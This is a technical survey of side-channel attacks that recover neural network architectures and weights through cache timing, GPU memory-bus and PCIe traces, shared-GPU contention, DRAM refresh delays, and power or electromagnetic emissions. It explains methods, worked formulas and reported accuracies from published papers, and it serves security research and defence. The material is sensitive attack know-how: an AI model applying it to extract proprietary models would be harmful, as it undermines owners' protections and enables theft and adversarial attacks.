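Knowing the three dimensions of the matrix multiplication separately resolves the ambiguity that the memory trace left about AlexNet's second layer. The dimensions are 256, 2,400 and 729 for the real layer, and 64, 9,600 and 676 for the alternative with 10 × 10 filters.

Fast libraries process large matrices block by block, in nested loops. OpenBLAS, the first library that Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas attacked, is open source, so the attacker can look up its block sizes and estimate the size of the matrices by counting loop iterations. The loop instructions are too close together in memory to tell apart, according to the 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy*, so the attacker instead monitors two functions that the loops call, checking them every 2,000 clock cycles. One copies a block of the input matrix and the other copies a slice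 of the filter matrix.

Each pass through the middle loop produces a recognisable pattern of one input copy, a run of filter copies, and then more input copies. Suppose the library uses blocks of 100 output positions, 80 units of filter length and 48 filters, and copies the filters in slices of 4. These sizes are invented to keep the numbers small. The attacker records 12 patterns, each with three input copies after the run. The run has 12 filter copies in four patterns and 10 in the other eight.

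- **Output positions.** One input copy before the run and three after it make four blocks. OpenBLAS divides any remainder equally between the last two blocks instead of leaving a small one at the end. If the last block takes 0.62 times as long as a full one, it holds about 62 positions, and the total is 2 × 100 + 2 × 62 = 324.
- **Number of filters.** The shorter runs come from the last two passes of the outer loop. There are eight of them, so each outer pass contains 8 / 2 = 4 middle passes, and there are 12 / 4 = 3 outer passes. The first handles 48 filters and the other two handle 10 × 4 = 40 each, for a total of 128.
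- **Filter length.** There are four middle passes. If the last takes 0.8 times as long as a full one, the length is 2 × 80 + 2 × 64 = 288.

The general formula for the dimensions that depend on timing is

dimension = (iterations − 2) × block size + 2 × (time of last block / time of full block) × block size

The attacker can now infer that the layer has 128 filters and an 18 × 18 output grid, since 18² = 324. If the previous layer had 32 filters, this layer has 32 input channels, so each filter covers 288 / 32 = 9 grid positions and is 3 × 3. If the previous layer's output was also 18 × 18, the padding is 1.

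### What the loop counts miss

The formula needs at least one full block for comparison. On Yan and colleagues' workstation, OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 output positions and 256 units of filter length. For a layer with a grid of 32 × 32 or smaller, the formula therefore gives only an upper limit of 1,024 positions. The filter count is more reliable because the library copies filters in slices of 24. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues round the result to the nearest multiple of 64, which designers commonly choose.

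Whole-number constraints fill some of the gaps. For one layer of ResNet-50, the trace showed only that the filter length was between 68 and 384, and the measured number of filters in the previous layer was 118. The length must be 118 times a square number. 118 fits the range, but the next possibility, 472, is too large, so the filters are 1 × 1.

Yan and colleagues infer the connections between layers from the time gaps between multiplications. Merging two paths takes extra time, so an unusually long gap suggests that a shortcut ends there. The shortcut must start at a layer whose output has the same dimensions, which usually leaves few options. An observer on the memory bus can instead read the connections directly from the addresses.

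To check for activation functions, the attacker can also monitor the standard mathematics library, which sigmoid and tanh generally call and ReLU does not. But the matrix dimensions don't show whether the designer used a pooling layer or a stride greater than 1, because both shrink the grid.

### From trillions of designs to sixteen

For networks that used OpenBLAS, Yan and colleagues reduced the number of possible designs from more than 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for VGG-16, and from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50.

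The number of candidate architectures before the attack depends on how one counts. Yan and colleagues allow 32 possible filter counts and 11 filter widths for a convolutional layer, or 352 combinations. Their starting figure of 5.4 × 10¹² matches 352 raised to the fifth power, with one factor for each of the five distinct types of layer they count in VGG-16. The preprint counted all 16 layers and started from about 4 × 10³⁵, yet it ended with the same 16 candidates. The preprint also assumed that an attacker without the cache trace would already know the number and types of layers.

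The number of candidates remaining is therefore the better measure. VGG-16's grid shrinks at four points, between its five blocks, and a choice between pooling and stride at each point would give exactly 2⁴ = 16 candidates. All 16 would then have the same number and size of filters, and therefore the same network size.

Unlike the attack on encrypted accelerators, this attack does not require physical access. The attacker cannot see the complete list of memory addresses and relies instead on knowledge of the library.

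### How much the attacker must know about the software

Yan and colleagues repeated the attack on Intel's MKL, a closed-source library. They analysed the compiled program to find the equivalent copying functions. To find the block sizes, they multiplied larger and larger matrices on their own machine and noted when the number of iterations went up. The results were weaker because MKL handles small matrices with a different routine that reveals only the largest dimension and the product of the other two. The attack left 64 candidate architectures for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50.

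In 2020 Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, who had earlier simulated Hua and colleagues' attack, published GANRED, an attack that requires neither shared code nor prior analysis of the library. The attacker uses Prime+Probe to record the cache timing of the victim's network, then does the same for their own networks on the same kind of machine. They try different versions of the first layer, keep the one whose timing is closest to the victim's, and move on to the next layer. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one component produces candidates and another compares them with real examples. Liu and Srivastava report recovering the exact structure of AlexNet and of VGG networks with 11, 16 and 19 layers.

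Working layer by layer keeps the search small. With 352 options for each of five layers, an attacker would test at most 5 × 352 = 1,760 layers instead of 5.4 × 10¹² complete networks. But an early mistake could distort every later comparison, and the attacker must be able to run the same software as the victim, though without needing to know how it works internally.

That last condition fails when the victim compiles the network. A deep learning compiler generates code for each layer and turns the network into a standalone program, so there is no common library to monitor. The compiler may also fuse neighbouring operations and choose different loops for the same layer in different networks. In the 2024 paper *DeepCache*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier cache attacks works on such programs, including GANRED, which assumes that the same layer always leaves a similar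 trace.

The compiler chooses a loop structure to suit each layer's dimensions, and the loops leave repeating patterns in the cache. A pattern's shape reflects the inner loops, and its frequency reflects the outer ones. Liu, Yuan and colleagues then trained a machine learning system to recognise these patterns, and it identified layer types and dimensions with over 80% accuracy in many complex cases. They assume that the attacker knows which compiler the victim used and can run the victim's program at will. Compilation therefore makes the attack harder, but a layer's dimensions still affect its memory accesses.

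### How much depends on sharing a processor

Every attack in this group stops working if no other program shares the victim's processor. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier research to claim that an attacker can get onto the same chip as a chosen victim in the cloud. Their own experiments were an easier test than a busy cloud server would be, because the attacker's and victim's programs ran under one operating system on one workstation, each fixed to its own core, and the network used a single thread.

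Flush+Reload is especially error-prone when other users run the same framework, because a fast read shows that some program called the function but not which one. When Hong and colleagues ran a network with a single convolutional layer alongside ResNet50, the attacker's average count of convolutions rose from 54.5 to about 369.

Yan and colleagues' method also works only when the CPU itself does the matrix multiplication. They chose CPUs because Facebook and Amazon then ran much of their inference (the use of trained networks) on them. When a CPU only launches work on a GPU, a program sharing the CPU's cache could at best recover the sequence of operations, as Hong and colleagues did. To learn the dimensions, an attacker has to observe the GPU or its connection to the host.

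## 2018 to 2026: GPU bus traces and shared GPUs

An attacker can observe a GPU by tapping the bus to its memory or the link to the host computer, or by running a program on the same chip. Researchers who recorded bus traffic recovered layer sequences, connections and approximate sizes, and in one case a whole network with its weights. Researchers who ran a program on the same GPU have usually learned less, and on recent hardware they have mainly identified which of a list of known models was running.

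### Why GPUs are harder to read

The accelerator that Hua and colleagues studied ran one layer at a time and wrote each result to memory. A GPU runs a network through more layers of software. A framework such as PyTorch passes each layer of the network to cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library of neural network routines, which chooses among seven ways of computing a convolution at run time. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, report that a single convolution can turn into more than ten kernels, and that a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500. The end of a kernel therefore often doesn't mark the end of a layer.

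The memory traffic is also harder to interpret. A GPU's caches serve some reads, so those reads don't appear in the bus trace. Hua and colleagues could assume that a region the chip only reads must contain weights, but on a GPU it may be scratch space that cuDNN set aside. A program's addresses also go through two translations before they reach the memory chips, and the attacker knows neither.

Hu and colleagues considered attacks on devices such as self-driving cars. A company sells many copies of a device, each running the same network, so an attacker who buys one and takes it apart can learn about the network in all of them. The attacker taps the GPU's memory bus and the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the host's processor. On the memory bus, the attacker sees the same things as in Hua and colleagues' work, and the contents may again be encrypted.

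### Decoding kernels like speech

The method, later published under the name DeepSniffer, starts with six measurements of each kernel:

- how long it ran, judging by the control messages on the PCIe link
- how much data it read from memory
- how much data it wrote
- the ratio of its reads to its writes
- the ratio of the previous kernel's writes to its own, which approximates the ratio of input to output
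- how many kernels back its most distant input came from

A pooling kernel, for example, writes less data than the kernel before it because it shrinks the grid of values. A kernel that adds a shortcut's values back into the main path reads data written many kernels earlier.

Many kernels still look alike. For example, ReLU and batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs) both read a grid of numbers and write another of the same size. Hu and colleagues got about 30% of kernels wrong when they classified each one separately.

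Speech recognition has the same difficulty, since many sounds are ambiguous until the listener hears the rest of the sentence. The order of layers in a network follows conventions, much as the order of words follows grammar. In an invented example, suppose a kernel's measurements favour ReLU over batch normalisation by 0.55 to 0.45, and the next kernel is clearly a ReLU. If a ReLU follows another ReLU 1% of the time but follows batch normalisation 60% of the time, the combined scores are 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055 for ReLU and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for batch normalisation, so the context makes batch normalisation the more likely answer.

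Hu and colleagues trained an LSTM instead of writing such rules by hand. An LSTM is a network that carries information forward along a sequence, and theirs gives each kernel a probability for every layer type. A decoder called connectionist temporal classification then searches for the most probable sequence of layers. In speech recognition, one sound lasts for many short slices of a recording, and the decoder merges neighbouring slices with the same label. It can likewise merge ten kernels labelled "convolution" into one layer. A blank label separates consecutive layers of the same type.

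They generated 8,500 random networks as training data, using common building blocks with random dimensions, and set aside a fifth of the networks for validation. They tested the decoder on published image classifiers. An error is a layer that the decoder missed, added or mislabelled.

| Network | Errors per 100 layers |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2.0 |
| VGG-19 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.7 |
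| ResNet-152 | 6.8 |
| Inception | 11.7 |
| NASNet-large | 13.2 |

Inception and NASNet have many parallel branches, which makes the order of their kernels harder to predict. Context helped most on complicated networks. A classifier without context made 18 errors per 100 layers on simple chains and 50 on networks with branches or shortcuts, while the LSTM, which uses context, made 6.5 and 10.4. The LSTM also stayed fairly accurate when measurements were poor. With random errors of 30% in the read and write volumes, it made 16 errors per 100 layers on the validation networks, up from about 8.

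The decoder was trained on random networks, so the victim's design does not have to be on a list of known networks. This is an advantage over methods that recognise published networks. The attacker still has to do the profiling in the same execution environment, so a different library or GPU could require new training.

### From kernels to connections and sizes

The addresses then show how the layers connect. As in Hua and colleagues' method, a layer that reads what an earlier one wrote must be connected to it. Sometimes the next layer's input is already in the cache, so the read never reaches the bus. Hu and colleagues fill these gaps by assuming that a layer whose output has no visible reader feeds the next layer in the sequence.

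The rule works because the cache mostly hides short connections. The data for a shortcut has to wait while the GPU runs other layers, and newer data usually pushes it out of the cache in the meantime. In layers that add two paths together, more than 98% of reads missed the cache and went to memory.

ReLU layers missed the cache just as often, so the amount they read from memory is almost exactly the size of their input. Since a ReLU's output is the same size as its input, this also gives the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after. The attacker works outwards from the ReLUs to estimate the size of every layer, and takes the sizes of the network's first input and final output from the copies that cross the PCIe link. The estimates were up to 98% accurate for convolutions and most other layers, but less accurate for fully connected layers, whose small inputs and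 outputs tend to stay in the cache.

These sizes don't determine the filter dimensions. At a stride of 1, a 3 × 3 filter with padding of 1 and a 5 × 5 filter with padding of 2 both leave the grid size unchanged. If the layer has 64 input channels and 64 filters, the first option needs 36,864 weights and the second 102,400. Hua and colleagues could tell such options apart by counting the addresses that held weights. Hu and colleagues used only the grid sizes in their equations, so they had to assume a filter width and stride before solving for the rest. Their reconstruction therefore gives less information about the number of weights than Hua and colleagues' did.

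In a complete attack on ResNet-18, the decoder missed one batch normalisation and added one ReLU, neither of which affects the sizes. The attack left more than one possible set of dimensions, but every version belonged to the ResNet family. Hu and colleagues built substitute models from the recovered designs and used these to find adversarial images meant to make the original give a particular wrong answer. Although the recovered architectures were only approximate, the images succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for substitutes based on other published ResNets and between 14.6% and 25.5% for those from other families.

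### A profiler in place of a probe

Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an NVIDIA Tesla K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013, and took the measurements with NVIDIA's profiling tool, nvprof, instead of a probe on the bus. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that tapping a bus would work. It is better evidence about records that a GPU makes of its own activity. Software can reconstruct most of the layer sequence from the volume of traffic, the dependencies and the duration of every kernel.

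Newer GPUs have much larger caches, which weakens the method for estimating sizes. The first convolution in ResNet-18 produces a 112 × 112 grid with 64 channels, or about 3.2 MB per image at four bytes per number. The K40's 1.5 MB cache could not hold the whole grid, so the next layer had to fetch it from memory. An H100 has 50 MB of cache and could keep the whole grid on the chip. But if the GPU processes 32 images together, the grids take up about 103 MB and most of the traffic returns to the bus. The amount of information in a trace therefore depends on the batch size as well as the network.

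### Reading the contents of the PCIe link

Hu and colleagues got timings and copy sizes from the PCIe link. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) read the contents of the messages. Before a GPU can run a network, the host has to send it the weights and the kernel code. For each run, the host then sends commands that launch the kernels, with arguments that include the data's dimensions. On an ordinary machine, all of this crosses the link unencrypted.

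Zhu and colleagues recorded the packets, put them back in order and worked out the undocumented format of NVIDIA's commands. They rebuilt a small classifier for handwritten digits, a VGG and a ResNet on three consumer GPUs (the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti). The copies had the same weights as the originals and were equally accurate on 10,000 test images.

Unlike a traffic pattern, this leak lets the attacker copy the numbers instead of inferring them from a set of candidates. Some newer data-centre GPUs can encrypt the link, which prevents the copying but leaves the size and timing of each transfer visible. Similarly, a log that included the launch commands would contain many of the dimensions outright, while a reader would have to infer them from a log that listed only volumes and times. Neither log would contain the weights unless it also recorded the data that the host sent when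 it loaded the network.

### When the compiler fuses layers

Hu and colleagues suggested that a compiler could make their attack harder, and gave TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, as an example. TVM can combine several operations into one kernel, which is called operator fusion. A convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU might run as a single kernel, with the intermediate results staying on the chip. The decoder then has to interpret one unfamiliar kernel instead of three familiar ones, and the method for estimating sizes no longer has a separate ReLU to start from.

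Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* that earlier machine learning attacks fail on networks that a compiler has optimised in this way. They train one model on GPU traces of networks compiled with TVM. It learns which operations the compiler fuses within and between layers, and estimates which operations a trace contains. A second model learns how operations and layers follow one another at run time, and uses this to predict the layer sequence. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones. It works on both convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time.

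Fusion probably hides more about the order of operations than about their size, because a fused kernel still has to read its input and weights and write a result. Batch normalisation and ReLU don't change the grid's size, so fusing them with a convolution leaves the size of the output the same. But if the compiler also fuses pooling, which shrinks the grid, the larger grid never reaches memory. This creates the same ambiguity that Hua and colleagues had to resolve with timing.

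With fusion, the attacker has to profile the compiler too, and a new version with different fusion rules could make that work obsolete.

### Sharing a GPU without partitions

A program that shares a GPU does not need a probe, but what it can observe depends on how the GPU divides its time and hardware. By default, programs take turns on an NVIDIA GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run side by side, each with a share of the computing units and memory, but they all use the same caches and memory bandwidth. The strictest option, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each user a separate partition with its own computing units, section of the cache and memory channels. It is available only on data-centre models.

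According to Hu and colleagues, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed in 2018 that a side channel on a GPU could reveal the number of neurons in a network. In *Leaky DNN*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recovered much more by exploiting the GPU's switches between programs. After each switch, the attacker's program runs a little slower because the victim's program has displaced some of its data, and the amount of slowdown depends on what the victim's program was doing. The attacker reads the effect from hardware performance counters and trains LSTMs to interpret it.

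Wei and colleagues attacked networks while they were being trained on a shared GPU, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. Training helps the attacker because the GPU repeats the same sequence of layers many thousands of times. They recovered the types and order of the layers, along with hyperparameters (settings chosen by the developer, such as filter sizes). Most later attacks on shared GPUs do not attempt to recover the architecture. But the attack relied on performance counters, and the profiling tools that read them now usually require administrator rights.

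An attacker can also time their own operations instead of reading counters. In the 2026 master's thesis *TEXAS*, Motta runs two spy programs one after the other. The first repeatedly fetches data through the GPU's texture units, which were originally for graphics. The second copies data from the GPU's main memory to the small memories beside its computing units, using a path dedicated to such copies. Both programs slow down when another program competes for the same hardware.

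Motta tested 30 models on the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070. A classifier combining both signals distinguished between convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, image-generating diffusion models and cryptocurrency mining with F1 scores above 0.90. The F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.63 for similar designs to 0.96 for distinct ones. The classifier had to be retrained for each GPU. The signals can therefore be used to identify the kind of work a GPU is doing fairly well, but they are much less reliable for telling closely related networks apart.

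### Delays from memory refresh

Some shared hardware is inside the memory chips. DRAM stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows, and repeatedly opening one row can change the contents of neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to corrupt other programs' data. As a defence, newer chips count how often the processor opens rows in each bank, a large block of rows. When the count reaches a limit, the chip refreshes the rows at risk, and it may block further access to the bank until the count comes down.

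Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, found that this defence creates a side channel. Two programs with data in the same bank share its counter, so a spy program that keeps reading its own rows has more delays when the victim is also using that bank. By monitoring 64 banks, the spy can track how busy each one is over time.

They used these pictures to identify which of 20 programs was running on a GPU under MPS. F1 scores ranged from 88.6% to 95.4% across four cards (an RTX 3070 Ti, an RTX 3080 and two RTX 4060s). They could also tell which of 40 animated characters the GPU was rendering. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share one memory, a spy program running on the GPU identified programs running on the CPU.

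The 20 programs came from general benchmark collections, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues did not try to recover a network's layers. The signal resembles a crude memory trace. It shows activity per bank, but not the addresses within a bank, the amount of data, or whether an access was a read or a write. It might distinguish layers that use memory very differently, but nobody could count a layer's weights from it directly.

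The attack requires the victim and the spy to use the same memory banks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think MIG may eliminate the leak because it gives each partition its own memory controllers. The standard for HBM3, a recent generation of the memory in data-centre GPUs, includes the same Rowhammer defence, but their experiments covered only the memory types used in consumer cards and the Jetson.

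### What partitions still share

MIG partitions on a GPU share one PCIe link to the host. In 2024, *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) showed that when one partition of an A100 transfers more data over this link, transfers in the others take longer.

Once the host has loaded an ordinary network onto the GPU, the network uses the link between them very little. Miao and colleagues therefore chose a victim whose language model supposedly did not fit in GPU memory, so software kept the weights in the host's memory and sent each layer's weights to the GPU when required. The traffic then follows the model's structure, because larger layers take longer to send and the GPU can reuse some weights without fetching them again.

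The attacker measured this traffic through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which reports GPU readings including power use, memory use and utilisation. Ordinary users can call its PCIe throughput function, which averages over 20 milliseconds. A classifier used these throughput readings to identify which of 12 language models was running with 93.75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for random guessing. All 12 were small by current standards, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and would have fitted comfortably in an A100's memory. The experiment shows that coarse readings can distinguish known models when weights are moving across the link. It did not test whether an observer could recover the number or size of the layers.

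Miao and colleagues found another clue in the A100's JPEG engine, a separate circuit that decodes images. This experiment used MPS, since MIG divides the engine between partitions. When a developer trains an image classifier, the engine decodes a batch of images and then waits while the network processes them. A larger network takes longer, so the engine is busy less of the time. Its utilisation was highest for AlexNet, followed by ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Utilisation also rose at the end of each pass through the training data, when the developer tested the network on separate images, because testing takes less computation per image than training.

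An observer would have to know the dataset and the GPU's speed to estimate a network's complexity this way. They would learn nothing if the developer decoded the images on the CPU or in advance. However, the attacker did not have to run anything on the GPU and only needed to query a utilisation reading every 200 milliseconds.

### Memory barriers across partitions

MIG's separate caches prevent attacks in which one program displaces another's cached data. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this but found that the caches still affect each other through memory barriers. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations take effect before its later ones. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, a barrier in one partition reaches the cache sections of the others and briefly slows certain reads there.

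Network software rarely issues barriers itself, but on these GPUs launching a kernel triggers one automatically. An attacker in another partition can therefore detect launches by timing its own reads. The barrier delays a read of roughly 1,570 clock cycles by only about 11 cycles, or 0.7%. Gu and colleagues found a type of read instruction whose timing is steady enough to detect the delay.

The resulting trace shows how often the victim launches kernels, which differs between language models because their operations take different amounts of time. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 language models while varying the prompts, and trained a classifier that identified the models with an average F1 score of 94.28%. The models included Llama-3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 1.3B and Flan-T5-Base, all of which are small enough to run on part of a GPU.

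One run of GPT-Neo launched about 19,000 kernels. The attacker took a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds, or 15,000 in three seconds, so even if the run took the full three seconds, there was more than one launch per measurement on average. The trace therefore shows how densely launches occur but does not separate them all. Reconstructing the layers one by one, as Hu and colleagues did, would need a much cleaner record that includes each kernel's memory traffic.

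The trace also shows how long the model's answer is. While the model processes the prompt, its kernels are long and the launches are spread out, then the launches come in quick succession while it generates the answer. Gu and colleagues could therefore measure how long the answer took to generate. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, this gave the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. An answer of about 30 tokens took around 1.8 seconds, or 0.06 seconds per token. The trace has about 300 measurements per token, which is why the count could be so precise.

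This precision depends on the GPU processing one prompt at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker may see that some answers ended earlier than others but cannot tell which prompt each answer belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that people who use a MIG partition often run one prompt at a time, while large services use bigger batches and are less likely to divide their GPUs. Other tenants add noise because their kernel launches trigger barriers too. In a test where one program deliberately signalled to another, the maximum rate fell from 1.57 kilobits per second with only those two programs on the GPU to 0.77 with two more programs each launching 3,000 kernels per second.

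The attack does not work on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier.

### Which results apply to current GPUs

The table lists the main attacks for which the tested hardware is clear. The dates are when each GPU came out.

| Work | What the attacker observes | What they recovered | Newest GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Traffic and duration of each kernel | Layer sequence, connections, approximate sizes | Tesla K40 (2013) |
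| Hermes | Contents of the PCIe link | Architecture and weights | RTX 2080 Ti (2018) |
| Leaky DNN | Slowdown after switching programs | Layer sequence and hyperparameters | GTX 1080 Ti (2017) |
| Miao and colleagues | PCIe traffic, JPEG engine use | Which known model | A100 (2020) |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Delays in memory banks | Which known program | RTX 4060 (2023) |
| Gu and colleagues | Frequency of kernel launches | Which known model, length of answer | H200 (2024) |
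| Motta | Competition for two data paths | Type of workload, sometimes the model | RTX 5070 (2025) |

The attacks that recovered a design are the oldest, and their accuracy figures should not be applied to current data-centre GPUs. The HBM in these GPUs is harder to tap, their caches filter more of the traffic, and compilers fuse more layers. But the work a layer's kernels do still depends on the layer's type and size, which is the relationship Hu and colleagues used. A detailed profiler record would remove the need to tap the memory, although someone would have to train a new decoder for the specific hardware and software.

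The attack on PCIe traffic should still be possible in principle wherever the host and GPU exchange unencrypted data, but the attacker would have to work out the command format of the newer GPU and its driver.

Of the attacks by other tenants, identifying known models has the best recent evidence. Gu and colleagues got the same results on the H100 and H200 with driver versions up to July 2025, and Motta's results include a consumer card from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Both used classifiers that choose from a fixed list, so their scores don't apply to unpublished models. Hong and colleagues' decision trees have the same limit.

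Some leaks between partitions have also closed. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that exploited the part of an A100 that translates memory addresses. It could identify convolutional networks, but only while they were loading, and NVIDIA says it has fixed the problem in the H100's generation. All partitions still share the PCIe link, so Miao and colleagues' approach should still work when a model's weights keep moving between the host and GPU. It is of little use against a model that stays in GPU memory.

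Less is known about Blackwell data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that these GPUs isolate partitions more strongly, which makes the barrier signal harder to distinguish from noise, but gave no details. The researchers also could not test partitions with NVIDIA's trusted execution environment switched on, because the company had not yet released the driver for that combination.

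## 2019 to 2026: power and electromagnetic emissions

The attacks on shared GPUs require a program on the victim's machine. An attacker who can get near the hardware can instead record its power draw or the radio waves it gives off. Since 2019, researchers have recovered architectures this way from microcontrollers, a small Google accelerator and consumer GPUs, at distances from a few millimetres to several metres.

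### Why computation produces a signal

A processor computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a small electric charge, so the chip draws more current when more transistors switch at once. Current in a wire creates a magnetic field, and rapidly changing current also radiates radio waves. A GPU draws much more current during a large matrix multiplication, which keeps most of the chip busy, than during the short pause before the next kernel. This difference is easy to measure, and it depends on the type and size of the operation.

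The numbers in the calculation have a much smaller effect. Some simple microcontrollers reset their data wires to zero before every instruction, so the power needed to load a value depends on how many of its binary digits are 1. Loading 15 (1111 in binary) takes slightly more power than loading 8 (1000).

### Reading a recording and testing a guess

In simple power analysis, the attacker looks at one or a few recordings and identifies the operations by their shape and duration. This doesn't work for weights, because noise hides the effect of a few bits.

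Correlation power analysis uses many power recordings made with known inputs. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how much power each input would take if the guess were right, and compares the predictions with the measurements. Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, and the power depends on the number of 1s in the product of the weight and the input, written in binary. The measurements below are invented.

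| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 3.0 |

The correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.996 for a guessed weight of 3 and −0.08 for a guessed weight of 5, so the weight is almost certainly 3. Real measurements are much noisier, so the attacker needs far more of them before one guess stands out.

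### A whole network from a microcontroller

*CSI Neural Network*, a 2018 preprint that appeared at USENIX Security in 2019, combines the two methods. The researchers ran small, fully connected networks on microcontrollers and recorded the emissions with a probe at the chip. On an 8-bit microcontroller, they recovered each part of the network as follows.

- **Activation functions.** ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are close, but tanh took as little as 52 microseconds on some inputs and sigmoid never less than 152.
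- **Neurons.** Multiplications and activation functions look different in the recording, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye.
- **Layers.** Every layer consists of the same two patterns, which makes the boundaries hard to see. The researchers tested whether a neuron's weights multiplied the network's inputs or the outputs of earlier neurons. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.
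- **Weights.** With 1,000 recordings, correlation recovered weights to about two decimal places. In one case the attack gave 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, an error too small to matter much in a neural network.

Once the attacker knows a layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. They can therefore recover the network one layer at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the network's size. But the deepest network in these tests had only three hidden layers of five or six neurons. The tests also used a microcontroller, which does one multiplication at a time, whereas a GPU does thousands at once, so its emissions mix many values together.

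### The magnetic field of a GPU's power cable

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks that used emissions and timing on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU. The 2021 attack recovered shallow, fully connected networks. The 2024 attack covered convolutional networks but assumed that the attacker already knew the victim's design.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, attacked larger GPUs with a three-dollar magnetic sensor. They placed it within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The GPU finishes each step of a network, such as a convolution or a ReLU, before it starts the next, and a sharp drop in current marks the boundary between them.

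Maia and colleagues trained an LSTM to label every sample in the recording with a type of step. The LSTM uses the samples before and after each point as context, much as Hu and colleagues' decoder used neighbouring kernels. Other networks then estimate the dimensions of each layer from the shape and duration of its part of the signal.

These separate estimates may contradict one another. Maia and colleagues therefore look for the whole numbers xᵢ that are closest to the estimates xᵢ* while still fitting together:

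minimise the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

One condition is that each layer's output has the same size as the next layer's input. If the estimates are 61 for the output and 65 for the input, the best common value is 63. This gives a valid network, but it may not be the right one, since the true value could be 64.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the LSTM labelled 96.8% of samples correctly. About three-quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which take the longest and are the easiest to recognise. The F1 score was 0.99 for convolutions but only 0.59 for sigmoid and 0.50 for average pooling. Per-sample accuracy can therefore be high even when many short steps are mislabelled.

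Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, they averaged 11.8 missed, added or mislabelled steps per 100. Since 40 networks had no errors, the other 24 must have averaged about 31 per 100. Their estimates of convolutional dimensions were 96% to 97% accurate.

The attacker needs to know the network's input size and have a similar GPU for profiling. When Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080 and attacked another, accuracy was 94.5% per sample. When they trained on five GPUs and tested on the GTX 960, an older GPU not among the five, accuracy fell to 61.3%.

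The network must also process enough inputs at once to keep the GPU busy, typically 64 to 96 images for the kind of network used on ImageNet. With a single image, the current doesn't stabilize during any step.

Even a perfect sequence would not show how the steps connect. A convolution that runs on the GPU appears in the recording even if no later step uses its result. Maia and colleagues added such steps to a network and found that the LSTM still labelled them correctly but the reconstructed design was wrong. A memory trace with addresses could expose the added steps, because it would show that no later step read their results.

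### One layer at a time on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions at the surface of Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices that draws about two watts. They compared these emissions with recordings of candidate layers.

They considered 5,528 options for each layer. Convolutions have 432, from combinations of nine filter counts, six filter widths, two activation functions, two strides and two kinds of padding. Depthwise convolutions, in which each filter covers a single channel, have 48, as do pooling layers. Fully connected layers have 5,000, from combinations of 1,000 possible output counts and five activation functions.

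An attacker cannot recognise each layer separately, because a layer's emissions also depend on the size of its input. The same pooling layer processes four times as much data after a convolution with 32 filters as after one with 8. A classifier trained in advance would have to cover every combination of layers, which is 5,528ᴺ cases for a network of N layers.

Kurian and colleagues avoid this by working through the layers in order. They run every option for the first layer on the device and keep the one whose emissions correlate best with the victim's. With that layer fixed, they try every option for the second. Each candidate therefore receives an input of the right size, and the search covers only 5,528 × N cases.

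| Layers | All combinations | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,528 | 5,528 |
| 2 | 30.6 million | 11,056 |
| 5 | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | 27,640 |
| 28 | 6 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 154,784 |

GANRED used cache timing to cut the search in the same way, but the attacker must be able to run their own networks on the device. Testing one layer takes about three hours, so MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days. The largest network in the tests, with 242 layers, would take a month.

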